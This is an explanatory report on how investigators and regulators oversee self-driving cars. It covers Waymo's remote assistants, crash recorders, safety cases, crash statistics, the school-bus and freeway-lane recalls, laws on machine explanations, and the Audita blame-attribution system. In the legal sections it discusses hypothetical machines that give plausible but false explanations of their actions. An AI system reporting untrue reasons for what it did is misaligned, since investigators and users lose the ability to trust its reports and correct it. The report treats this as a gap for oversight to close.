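The report argues that even milliseconds matter when a car needs guidance in a dangerous situation, and it cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous. For remote assistance, the time a person takes to think matters far more than the network delay. If an assistant in the Philippines needs five seconds to look and answer, the two network delays bring the total to 5.5 seconds, during which a car at 35 mph travels 86 m. Moving the assistant to the United States would shorten that distance by about 3 m. Waymo acknowledges that its assistants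 can't help avoid a collision in real time, and its cars have to do that alone.

Network delay is also a poor explanation for the Austin error. The car was standing still while it waited, and because it had already stopped for the signals, even a picture several seconds old would probably have shown them. Markey asks in his report whether the assistant had an American driving licence, but the NTSB had placed the assistant in Michigan, and the Waymo assistants Markey found to lack American licences are based overseas. Better connections and stricter licensing may be worthwhile for other reasons, but neither would clearly have prevented this mistake.

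### How many cars per assistant?

In February 2026, Waymo had about 3,000 cars and about 70 assistants on duty at any time, or roughly 43 cars per assistant. This ratio overstates the workload because some cars are always parked or charging. Waymo's cars drove about 4 million miles a week. If they averaged 15 mph on the road, about 1,600 would be driving at once on average, or 23 per assistant.

These figures also set an upper limit on the amount of help, which Waymo wouldn't quantify. With seventy people on duty at all times, assistants work 11,760 hours a week. Spread over 400,000 rides, that is at most 1.8 minutes of attention per ride, or about 10.6 seconds per mile. If each answer took 20 seconds, the cars could receive at most one answer every 1.9 miles on average. The true rate is probably much lower, since assistants must spend some time waiting for requests, but the upper limit is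 too high to show that help is rare.

An average is also a poor guide to periods of unusually high demand. If a power cut darkened the traffic lights in a large city and 1,000 cars asked for help at once, 70 assistants taking 20 seconds per car would need almost five minutes to reach the last one. Until then, the waiting cars would have to stay safe or resolve the problem themselves. Under that pressure, assistants might also answer faster and check less.

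Companies have some reason to withhold the number of requests for remote help. May Mobility argues that the figures aren't comparable between companies and could mislead, and Waymo considers the raw count immaterial because its cars resolve most requests on their own. A cautious car that often requests help could also be safer than one that rarely does. Motional instead discloses that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. The cars' problems have changed, but the total number of requests could have risen or fallen.

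The number of wrong answers would be more useful. If assistants answered 100,000 questions a week and got one in 1,000 wrong, they would give 100 wrong answers a week, most of them probably harmless. Waymo measures whether its assistants answer correctly and how long they take, and it immediately suspends the certification of anyone who makes a mistake until they have retrained. In 2025 it also had the testing company TÜV SÜD audit the programme. TÜV SÜD examined training and daily operations and confirmed that they followed an industry best-practice guide, but Waymo's description of the audit doesn't include an error rate.

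### After a collision

A remote assistant may help most after a crash, when a car's software may not correctly identify what the car has hit. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a car run by Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car struck her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m).

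Pulling over is normally a sensible way to reach a minimal risk condition, but in this case it caused further injury. A remote assistant who saw the woman could have prevented that only if the car had waited for an answer. According to Waymo's letter, its cars are designed to pull over after detecting a collision, whether or not an assistant confirms it. An alert reaches the assistant in about 100 ms, but the assistant then needs time to look.

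Waymo's cars don't always move immediately after a collision, though. In January 2026, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit a pupil near a school in Santa Monica, California. The pupil fell, then walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB, the car stopped in its lane, and an assistant in Novi called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the kerb. That order leaves time to look for someone under the car. It's unclear from the NTSB's account whether the assistant could see the road directly beneath or beside the car on camera, as an assistant would have needed to in the Cruise crash.

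### What the screen would need to show

None of the seven letters reports testing which display best helps a remote assistant catch an error. In *Engaging with AI*, a measure of certainty helped people decide when to rely on software, so a company could try showing the assistant the car's estimate, for example "stop arms detected, 90%".

In Austin, such a display might have made the assistant look again. But when the car is wrong, the same display could lead the assistant to agree with it, and the company would lose the assistant's independent judgement. The software could avoid this by showing the estimate only after the assistant has answered. If the answer and the estimate differed, the software would enlarge the part of the image where the car had detected the stop arms and ask the assistant to confirm.

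The screen could also show what each answer would do, such as "Yes: keep waiting" and "No: drive past". An assistant who knows that "No" will send a car past a school bus may take longer to answer than one who thinks they are labelling a picture. Splitting the question into "Is this a school bus?" and "Are its signals on?" would add a second or two and leave a clearer record.

A company could compare these designs without putting anyone at risk. Waymo already trains its assistants with playback of real events. It could show them recorded buses, some with active signals and some without, and vary the display at random. Counting wrong "No" answers separately would matter most, because those send the car past the children. To distinguish a 2% error rate from a 1% rate with reasonable confidence, it would need about 2,300 answers per display, which would take about 13 hours at 20 seconds each.

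The test would help investigators only if companies also recorded what assistants saw during real requests. May Mobility records its assistants' screens throughout their shifts, and Aurora starts recording when an assistant opens the software. Waymo logs every interaction but doesn't specify in its letter whether the log includes the pictures on the assistant's screen.

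## What can investigators and regulators verify?

An investigator arrives after the event and works with whatever somebody recorded and kept. With self-driving cars, that somebody is usually the company whose software is in question. The main kinds of evidence differ in who holds them and what they can prove:

| Evidence | Who holds it | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
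| Recorder data | The company | Speed, braking and who was driving | Why the car acted |
| Safety case | The company | What the company argued and tested | Whether the argument holds on the road |
| Crash reports and fleet statistics | The company writes them, and regulators publish part | How often the cars crash | Dangerous driving that ends without a crash |
| Outside cameras and witnesses | Schools, police and passers-by | What the car did at one place and time | What the software calculated |

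### What recorders must store

Most new cars carry an event data recorder, which saves a few measurements from the seconds around a crash. The European Union has required one in all new cars since July 2024. The United States doesn't, but Part 563 of its federal vehicle-safety regulations lists what a recorder must store if a manufacturer fits one, including speed, accelerator position, brake use and airbag timing. The long-standing requirement is five seconds of speed and pedal data before the crash, sampled twice a second, so a car travelling at 20 m/s moves 10 m between samples. A December 2024 rule extends this to 20 seconds at ten samples a second, and was originally due to apply to vehicles built from September 2027.

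These recorders suit collisions between vehicles, but they might store nothing about a collision that could kill a child. The American rule requires a recording when an airbag fires or when the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. If a 2,200 kg car hits a 30 kg child at 17 mph, the impact changes the car's speed by only about 0.4 km/h. Hard braking at 8 m/s² would add 4.3 km/h in the same interval, but the total would still be below the threshold.

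Automated cars also need a record of who was driving. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires a data storage system that records when the system switches on or off, when it asks the driver to take over, when the driver overrides it, and when it begins an emergency manoeuvre. If the log shows a takeover request at 08:30:41 and the driver turning the wheel at 08:30:47, a court can tell that the system was still driving when the car hit a cyclist at 08:30:44. The log also holds a code for the type of reason for the takeover request, such as a system failure, but it doesn't show why the system steered toward the cyclist.

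California law comes closer to what an investigator needs. Section 38750 of the state's Vehicle Code requires a self-driving car to have a separate mechanism that captures sensor data for at least 30 seconds before a collision and stores it in a read-only format. The data must be kept for three years. Engineers could use it to run a counterfactual test if the company had also kept the software version, but the section doesn't mention keeping software.

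### A safety case is the company's own argument

A safety case sets out why a company believes its system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It breaks a broad claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. One such claim might be that the car stays stopped for a school bus with its stop arms out. The evidence might be tests of how well the car detects the arms, simulated encounters with buses, and records of real encounters.

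The best-known standard for self-driving safety cases is UL 4600, which the American standards organization UL first published in 2020, with Philip Koopman as principal author. It lists the subjects a safety case must address and requires an independent assessment, but it doesn't prescribe a technology or set a pass mark. Waymo has published how it builds its safety case, but not the complete case with its evidence.

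The company writes its own safety case and usually chooses and pays the assessor, and people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. For example, a British Nimrod aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people preparing the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for decades, and had missed serious dangers.

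Defenders reply that no outsider knows the system well enough to write the argument, and that a fixed government test would encourage companies to prepare for the test. Both points are reasonable, but they make it more important that outsiders can prove the argument wrong. UL 4600 helps because it calls for safety performance indicators, measurements that would show if a claim is false. For the school bus claim, the company could promise fewer than a stated number of illegal passes per 10,000 encounters and then publish the count, so that outsiders could check the promise without seeing the software.

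### Crash reports

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. The version of its standing order in force since June 2025 gives them five days to report serious crashes, including those in which a car strikes a pedestrian. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) shows the order working as intended. Waymo told the agency about the collision in Santa Monica on the day it happened. Five days later, Waymo filed the written report and NHTSA opened an investigation.

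The company writes the description of the crash, and that description can mislead by leaving things out. After a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023, Cruise sent NHTSA a report that omitted the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. In 2024, Cruise admitted to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Regulators could establish what had happened because there was video of the dragging, but a false account of why the planner acted as it did would have been much harder to expose.

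The order also covers only crashes, so a car that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone doesn't trigger a report. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency opened its first school bus investigation because of a media report. The car had turned across the front of a bus in Atlanta and passed near children who were getting off.

### Are Waymo's cars safer than human drivers?

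Waymo regularly publishes comparisons with human drivers. In December 2025, the company claimed 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer with injured pedestrians, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports newer claims of 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with any injury.

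Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, most of them at Waymo, set out the method in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. They divide the number of crashes of a given severity by the miles Waymo's cars drove with nobody at the wheel. They compare this rate with a human rate estimated from police crash records and mileage in the same areas. They raise the human rate to allow for injuries not reported to the police, and adjust it because Waymo's cars spend more time in busy districts.

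Suppose the cars had 9 serious crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 100, a reduction of 91%. If the researchers had overestimated the human rate by a factor of two, the true reduction would still be 82%. The estimate would have to be about 11 times too high for the difference to disappear. The count of 9 is also partly due to chance, and the fleet's long-run average could be from 4 to 17 crashes over the same distance, but even 17 would be a large improvement. The evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes is therefore fairly strong, even though the company produced it.

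Critics have better grounds for doubting what people infer from these figures. The human rate includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic braking, so the advantage over a sober driver in a new car is probably smaller. Koopman and others also point out that nobody can yet tell from the figures whether the cars cause fewer deaths. About 1.25 people die on American roads per 100 million miles driven, which is lower than the rough figure in Mobileye's argument. A fleet would have to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower, and much further if even one person died.

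NPR reports that analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support Waymo's claim. The analyses may not be independent, because Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter, has also published its articles in Ars Technica. An analyst who starts from the company's crash reports can't detect crashes that the company failed to report.

An average over all driving can hide a fault that appears only in rare situations. Waymo's cars have illegally passed school buses and driven into closed freeway lanes, but the company reported no collisions from these events, so they do not appear in crash statistics.

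### Cameras the company doesn't own

Evidence from outside the vehicle has already corrected an early account of a self-driving car hitting a child in Santa Monica. NHTSA's first summary described a child who ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a different account, based on footage from a school surveillance camera and the self-driving car's own cameras. Five cars were queuing at a stop sign by the school. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the SUV in front.

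The difference matters because NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough near a school at drop-off time. A driver who sees parents' cars queued outside a school has a particular reason to expect a child to appear between them.

The car was traveling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone when the collision happened, about 40 feet (12 m) past the end of a 15 mph zone. At a steady 17 mph, it would have left the 15 mph zone about 1.6 seconds before the collision. The NTSB's preliminary report doesn't give the car's speed inside that zone, but the car's own speed record should show it.

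Investigators can check that speed record against video from a fixed camera. If they measure the road markings, they can count the frames the car takes to pass them and calculate its speed without any data from the company. At 17 mph, a car moves about 25 cm between frames of video shot at 30 frames a second.

Investigators can't check every claim with video. After the collision, Waymo said that its car had braked to under 6 mph before contact, and that according to its model an attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. The surveillance footage could confirm the first figure if the view was clear enough. The second depends on a model of how people react and on the speed at which the hypothetical driver is assumed to be travelling. The comparison would change if a careful parent would have passed the queue at 10 mph, and video can't show how fast that parent would have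 driven.

School buses carry outside cameras too. In the Austin case, where a remote assistant wrongly answered "No", the bus had stop-arm cameras that photograph vehicles passing while the arms are out, according to NTSB. Such cameras can prove a violation, but they don't record how many cars stopped correctly, so investigators can't calculate a violation rate from them alone.

### A fix tested by what happened next

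Waymo's school bus recall shows how outsiders can test a company's explanation without seeing the software. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA on 10 December 2025, attributes the problem to a software release dated 20 August that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Waymo's cars are designed to move out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. After the release, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car could then drive on to clear the way.

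This is a fault in the order of priorities, like the one that made a car squeeze past a cyclist because "avoid staying blocked" ranked above "avoid harm". Waymo changed the software so that getting out of the way no longer took priority over staying stopped. It updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November, before it filed the recall.

The illegal passes continued, though they should have stopped if that was their only cause. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall's remedy works. It explained that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times.

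The later incidents show that the fix was incomplete, but they don't show that it was useless. NHTSA hasn't published the counts, and the period after the fix is longer. If the cars drove 2 million miles a week in the nine weeks from mid-September to the fix, and 3 million a week in the 19 weeks from then to the end of March, they drove 18 million miles before it and 57 million after. Even if the fix had halved the rate of illegal passes, about 61% of the incidents would have come after it. Schools and journalists had also started looking for incidents.

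Some evidence suggests that the stated cause was not the only one. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six incidents in the city "since May", a period that began months before the August release. Any incident before that release must have had another cause. The incident with the remote assistant happened in January 2026, after the fix, and a change to the car's priorities would not have corrected a person's wrong answer.

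Waymo could test its explanation by rerunning the recorded incidents on the old software with the get-out-of-the-way feature switched off. If a car still passed the bus, the company would have to look for another cause. Waymo's recall report mentions "successful validation" of the new software but doesn't describe the validation. NHTSA now says it will look for the causes of the later incidents.

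Waymo answered the query by saying that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is encouraging but weak evidence, because a citation requires somebody to see or film the car and the police to act. By early December 2025, Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault, while the Atlanta and Austin school districts had together documented 25 incidents. Topka (2025) had asked about the 19 Austin incidents in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to Waymo, and whether the company would stop driving there at school pick-up and drop-off times. The months since March also include the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

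A better answer would give the number of stopped school buses the cars encountered each month and the number they passed illegally. Waymo could collect both figures with its cars' cameras, and the districts could check a sample against footage from their stop-arm cameras.

### Closed freeway lanes

The construction-zone recall followed a similar but faster course. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 events. Six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs in April, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction on 18 May. Waymo restricted freeway driving, decided in June to recall 3,871 vehicles, and began resuming freeway trips on 25 June with updated software.

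According to the report, the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognize the construction zone. The first is a planning fault, in which the car recognizes the zone and enters anyway, and the second is a perception fault. The report doesn't give the number of events with each cause, so an outsider can't judge whether the fix matched the faults.

Waymo's cars began entering closed lanes again in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, all without collisions. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction closure near Burlingame, California. The next day, another car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic.

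On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The department acted because new construction zone incidents came after the company's corrective actions, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The ban will stay until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. Waymo stopped its commercial freeway rides in every other market the same day (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

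Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that one concerns closed freeway lanes, for which the company was still working on a remedy. The other concerns police officers directing traffic by hand, and followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo had completed the update for this second recall on 6 November. Rivers reports that Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet.

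California could ban the cars without establishing why they entered the closed lanes. To lift the ban, it needs evidence that the next fix works, and a few weeks without an incident won't provide it. If cars used to enter one closure in 1,000, they would have to encounter about 3,000 closures without entering any to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen. Waymo can collect some of these encounters outside California, where it still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

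### Does any law require a faithful explanation?

None of the main laws on automated vehicles and machinery requires a machine's explanation of its action to be faithful. They require records, reports and arguments, and some of them punish companies for misleading the authorities:

| Law | What it demands | What it demands of explanations |
|---|---|---|
| US federal crash-reporting order | Reports of certain crashes, the serious ones within five days | A description of the crash, not of the software's reasons |
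| California's Vehicle Code and permit rules | A permit, and sensor data from before a collision | No duty to explain an action |
| UN regulation on automated driving systems | A safety case, an audited safety management system, tests, and reports from cars in use | An argument for the system's safety, not reasons for each action |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Authorization, and information for regulators and investigators | Companies may not mislead regulators about safety |
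| EU Machinery Regulation | Records of safety-related decisions | Some machines must tell operators what they will do and why |

NHTSA, the U.S. federal regulator, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that it doesn't approve new vehicle systems in advance. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet its standards, and the agency investigates possible defects afterwards. California requires a permit, which is why it could act against Waymo within a week of the November incidents. Since July 2026, a state law known as AB 1777 has also let police issue a notice of noncompliance to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, which creates a record even when there is no crash.

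The UN regulation prepared for a vote in June 2026 relies heavily on the safety case, so the objection that companies write their own safety cases applies to it too. It partly addresses this objection by requiring audits and reports from cars in use. For example, a company that claimed its cars stay stopped for school buses would have to keep checking that claim after approval.

Britain's Act sets a more general standard, requiring self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act also makes it an offence for a company to give the authorities false or misleading information relevant to safety, or to withhold such information. This could cover a false account of why a car crashed, if the company gave it to a regulator, but it wouldn't obviously cover a false "slowing for a pedestrian" message on a passenger's screen. The Act also creates inspectors who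 investigate incidents without assigning blame. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, comes closest to regulating explanations, but it covers robots and other machines, not road vehicles. Machines with "self-evolving behaviour", a phrase meant to cover machine learning, must be able to record data on the decisions of their safety software. Manufacturers must keep this data for a year, but only to prove to an authority that the machine complies, and the regulation gives injured workers no right to see it.

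The same regulation requires such machines, where relevant, to communicate their planned actions comprehensibly to operators, including "what it is going to do and why". A robot could satisfy that wording with a clear, plausible explanation that is false. To enforce a requirement that explanations be true, an inspector would need a counterfactual test like those researchers have used to audit driving models' stated reasons, and the regulation doesn't prescribe one.

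### Black boxes for robots

Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed in 2017 that every robot should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which they called an "ethical black box". It would continuously store what the robot sensed, what its motors did and what its control software decided, with the time of each. If a care robot failed to call for help after its user fell, an investigator could find out whether it had detected the fall and decided not to call, or had never detected it.

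The transparency standard that Winfield and colleagues described in draft is now IEEE 7001-2021. It defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5, separately for users, the public, certifiers, accident investigators and legal experts. A buyer can demand a high level for investigators and a lower one for the public. The standard is voluntary. A level describes what a robot can disclose, so somebody still has to test whether a particular explanation is true.

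A black box also records only one machine. In a warehouse, one program may plan the work, another may route the vehicles and a third may control an arm, and each may come from a different company. After an accident, each company has a reason to blame the others and dispute their logs.

### Dividing responsibility between machines

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, propose a system for such cases. Every program signs each message it sends and lists the earlier messages it acted on. A recorder regularly seals the messages with a cryptographic code, and every company keeps a copy of the code. If somebody later alters or deletes a message, the codes no longer match.

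After an accident, Audita first discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome. It then looks for the smallest set of commands whose removal would have prevented the accident, and gives each command in the set a degree of responsibility

ρ = 1 / (n + w)

where n is the number of commands in the set and w is the number of other facts the calculation has to hold fixed.

Suppose two programs each tell an arm to start while a worker is inside its enclosure, and either command alone would start it. Removing one command wouldn't prevent the accident, as with the pedestrian and the red light, but removing both would, so n is 2, w is 0 and each program gets a degree of ½. If a lock had blocked one of the commands, Audita would discard that command and the other program would get 1. Audita can also treat a missing command as a cause, such as a supervisor's failure to order a halt. The degrees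 needn't add up to 1, so they aren't shares of the damages.

Before Audita reports a suspected cause, it reruns the events without that cause. It also separates causing an accident from being at fault, and finds a program at fault only if the program broke a duty that the operator registered in advance.

Du and Chen compared Audita with language models that read a log and name a culprit. Their benchmark consists of simulated incidents with structures taken from 42 public records of robot accidents. Audita made no errors on it, and in 300 accidents that were nobody's fault it blamed nobody. The language models named somebody every time, although the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. Like Audita, the benchmark calculates the right answers by rerunning the events, under much the same definition of a cause. The perfect score therefore shows that Audita applies the definition correctly, but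 not that a court would accept the definition.

On real failures by a group of language models solving arithmetic problems, where the answers were harder to recover, Audita's error was 0.16 and the language-model judge's was 0.59. When Du and Chen kept the causes the same and changed only the duties, the finding of who was culpable changed in 69.8% of cases. A company that writes the list of duties can therefore influence who is found culpable without changing the evidence.

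Audita also depends on two conditions that many robots don't meet. The software must run exactly the same way twice, and the programs must influence one another only through recorded messages. If one robot pushes a box into another's path without sending a message, the record won't show that influence.

The list of messages that a program reports acting on is a stated reason for its action. Rerunning the events without a cited message can test whether that message contributed to the accident, a test that most explanations don't allow. But a vision-language-action model decides inside a single network, with no signed messages to remove, so Audita could show that the model's command caused an injury but not why the model gave it.
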